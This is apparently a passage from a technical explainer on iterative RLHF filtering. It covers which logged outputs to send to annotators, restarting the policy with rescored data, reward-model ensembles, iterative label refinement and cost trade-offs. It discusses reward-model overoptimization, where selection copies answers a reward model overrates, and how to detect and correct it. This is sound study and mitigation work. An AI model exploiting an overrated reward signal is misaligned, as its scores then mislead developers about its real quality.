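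Their language-model experiment is close to filtering with renewal. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 500 steps on the best of eight answers while the reward model kept learning. Another AI model compared the results on 817 questions. The version with the checkpoint-based correction had a small advantage over the version without it, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. A version that also used the labelling model's preferences during selection won 440 comparisons and lost 256, but a developer can't query annotators about every candidate. The experiment had no run with a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show that renewal did harm.

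### Which logged outputs to label

A comparison needs two answers, so the developer can pair a logged answer with a new answer to the same conversation, preferably from another version of the model. The logged answers the developer chooses determine which errors the comparisons can reveal.

| Outputs sent to annotators | Errors they find well | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Common errors anywhere in the log, including good answers with low scores | Rare errors among the highest scores |
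| Highest-scoring | Overrated answers that the next round would copy | Good answers that the filter drops |
| Those on which several reward models disagree | Errors that one reward model makes and others don't | Errors that all of them share |

Labeling only the kept outputs, which the next version will train on, can't show what the filter wrongly discards. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes a safety-score threshold with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for detecting unsafe answers. Of 100 unsafe answers, it would flag 55, along with about 7 safe ones. Someone who checked only the flagged answers would find the threshold right 89% of the time and never see the 45 unsafe answers it missed. Similarly, someone who checked only the outputs a quality filter kept would miss good answers that the reward model underrated, and the next reward model is likely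 to go on underrating them.

Comparisons among top-scoring answers are also harder to learn from, because two answers from the top tenth are often close in quality. The helpfulness reward model in Llama 2 matched annotators' preferences on 80.7% of pairs where they had marked one answer significantly better, but on 54.7% of pairs with a negligible difference. Pairing a top-scoring answer with an ordinary one gives a clearer test of whether its high score is justified.

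Disagreement between reward models is easy to measure and shows which prompts are likely to yield informative labels. It can't replace a random sample, because several models can make the same mistake, as in the ensembles whose members all overrated lists. A sensible default is to divide the labelling budget among all three groups and hold back some of the random comparisons as a test set. Llama 2's developers held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch. None of the experiments described here compares these ways of sampling a deployment log, so the best proportions are unknown.

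Even a large random sample contains only answers the policy already writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that if the best answer to a prompt is unlikely, ordinary sampling may never produce it for annotators to judge. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in a pair of sampled answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds new comparisons to a growing pool and trains the reward model with an extra term that favours reward models under which some policy could score highly. This encourages the policy to try answers nobody has judged yet. The method may suit a research run better than a live assistant, because the assistant's users would receive these untested answers.

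### Restarting without losing the data

When Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy, PPO generated new answers from the beginning, so the restart removed the effects of earlier optimization. In filtering, the training data carries those effects. If a developer fine-tunes the starting model only on the answers kept from the latest version, ideal training reproduces those answers and ends with the same policy as before. The restart would undo side effects of repeated fine-tuning, such as forgotten skills, but not the accumulated selection.

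A restart that also corrects earlier selection needs the older answers and a new set of scores:

1. Store every output, including those the filter discards, with its full conversation, its system prompt and the version that wrote it.
2. Add the new comparisons to all earlier ones and train a new reward model from its original checkpoint.
3. Score the whole store again. Scores from different reward models have no common zero point, so the old scores can't be mixed with the new ones.
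4. Select from all versions' answers, ranking within each prompt where possible and within each type of prompt otherwise.
5. Fine-tune the starting model on the selection, together with any anchor data.

In the three-answer example, four answers from the starting model and four from each later version would almost certainly include the best answer. Four answers from the latest version alone would include it only 2% of the time.

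Generating answers with the current policy saves computation. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found it far more sample-efficient to draw answers from each successive model than to draw them all from the starting checkpoint. Its iterative runs fine-tuned each model on 2,048 best-of-32 answers. To test methods of preventing forgetting, the researchers collected the best answers from the successive models and then trained the starting checkpoint on them, so the final model didn't inherit those models' parameters.

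### What developers have reported

Llama 2's developers collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive chat models, V1 to V5. Before each new version, they gathered comparisons of the latest models' answers to keep the reward model accurate on such answers. The two answers in each comparison came from different model variants. Up to V4, the developers used only best-of-n selection and fine-tuning, then they added PPO after the fine-tuning step. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated all the selected answers, and the developers fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

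Through V3, each version trained only on answers from the version before it. V3 improved overall but became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems, which the developers noticed by reading outputs. They then added the top-scoring answers from all earlier versions. They report that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but they give no figures. They had kept renewing the reward model throughout, so renewing it doesn't by itself prevent a policy from forgetting.

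They also checked progress with a more general reward model trained on public data. Its scores had not diverged from those of their own reward model. They suggest that repeatedly updating their reward model may have prevented this, but they had no comparison run without the updates. The latest policy won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge, though their own reward model showed a larger advantage.

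The best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, also changed with training. For one version trained with human feedback, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers per prompt. The developers recommend readjusting it as training proceeds. A developer who relies on logged answers can't do this, because those answers were already generated at whatever temperature the assistant used. The Llama 2 project trained on no Meta user data, so it is evidence about repeated selection and renewal but not about logs.

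*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar loop. For each prompt from its annotation work, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. For some capabilities, it sampled from the checkpoint best at them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeated updates of preference data, reward models and test prompts as normal in production. Meta's 2026 report on its character chatbots shows such a loop running on real traffic. None of these accounts measures how much renewal contributed.

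### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tested three ways to combine their scores. In the table's example, the five models score answer A at 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 0.4, and answer B at 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5.

| Rule | A | B | Selected |
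|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.64 | 1.50 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 1.40 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.44 | 1.50 | B |

Averaging the reward models' scores can still select an answer that one model scores very low. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, but can be too cautious.

All three rules improved the final gold score under best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, which is between six and seven ideal rounds of best-of-4. The gain over a single reward model was up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization in this range, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times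 as large, which reduced its performance. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

These results are strong for errors that vary with the random seed, but not for errors the models share. Coste and colleagues also left open whether ensembles help when the developer keeps renewing the reward model. Wolf and colleagues answered this only in part, because they combined reward models from different iterations instead of training several on the same pooled data. Scoring a log of a million outputs with five models takes five million scores, which usually cost much less than a comparable number of human labels.

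### Using comparisons to repair the training set

Annotators' comparisons can also change the training data without a reward model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces *iterative label refinement*, which starts from a set of prompts with imperfect answers. In each round, the developer splits the set in half, trains one model on each half and has each model write new answers for the half it didn't see. An annotator compares every new answer with the existing one. The preferred new answers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the set, and the developer trains a fresh copy of the base model on the result.

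The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training examples. Suppose 400 of 1,000 existing answers are right and a new answer is right half the time, independently of the old one. In 300 pairs only the new answer is right, and in 200 only the old one. Without the 15% limit, an annotator who picks the right answer 60% of the time would add 180 right answers and remove 80, raising the total to 500. So even poor judgement can improve the set if the new answers are good enough. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without any comparison, performance fell.

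Small models simulated unreliable supervision by writing the initial answers and judging the new ones, on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Refinement beat DPO in all four settings, while DPO brought little or no improvement over the initial model. Hired participants then wrote 1,000 answers in one to two minutes each and made 1,000 comparisons per round. Refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. One participant had described a "random forest" as an unmapped wood, and an annotator replaced this with a correct explanation of the machine-learning method. Annotators chose fewer new answers in the second round, so the benefit may fade.

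The method could repair a filtered log by replacing a kept answer only when a person prefers a new one. Checking 100,000 kept answers would take 100,000 human comparisons, so the method suits a small, important part of the training set. Ye and colleagues compared it only with DPO. No one has tested whether it works better than using the same labels to improve the reward model for filtering.

### Comparing cost and effect

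Some methods try to renew the reward model without new human labels. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of a human-labelled dataset, let it label the rest and retrained it on the labels it was most confident about. The reward model improved by 7.88% on average and came close to models trained on all the human labels. Later rounds helped less and could do harm without careful filtering. The method needs fewer human labels, but the reward model's confident mistakes go into its next training set.

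Of the remedies here, pooled human comparisons have the best evidence. Restarting the policy makes them more useful because it gives the new reward model better answers to choose from. Adding an ensemble is reasonable when labels are noisy and computing time costs less than annotation.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it corrects | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons, pooled with old ones | Human labels every round and longer reward-model training | Errors on answers the policy now writes | Annotators' mistakes, and habits present in both answers of a pair |
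| Reweighted old comparisons | Retraining the reward model | Too much emphasis on answers the policy no longer writes | Errors on answers missing from the old data |
| Restart with all answers scored again | Storage, scoring and a full fine-tuning run | Forgotten skills, lost variety and earlier bad selections | Errors in the new reward model |
| Ensemble with a cautious rule | About five times the reward-model training and scoring | Errors that differ between reward models | Errors they share |
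| Correction from successive checkpoints | Extra scoring and gradient calculations | Some answers that the previous reward model overrated | Errors that retraining doesn't change |
| Iterative label refinement | One human comparison per proposed answer and two extra models per round | Wrong answers in the training set | Mistakes that annotators make consistently |
| Reward model that labels its own data | Computing time | A shortage of labelled comparisons | Confident errors, which it may reinforce |
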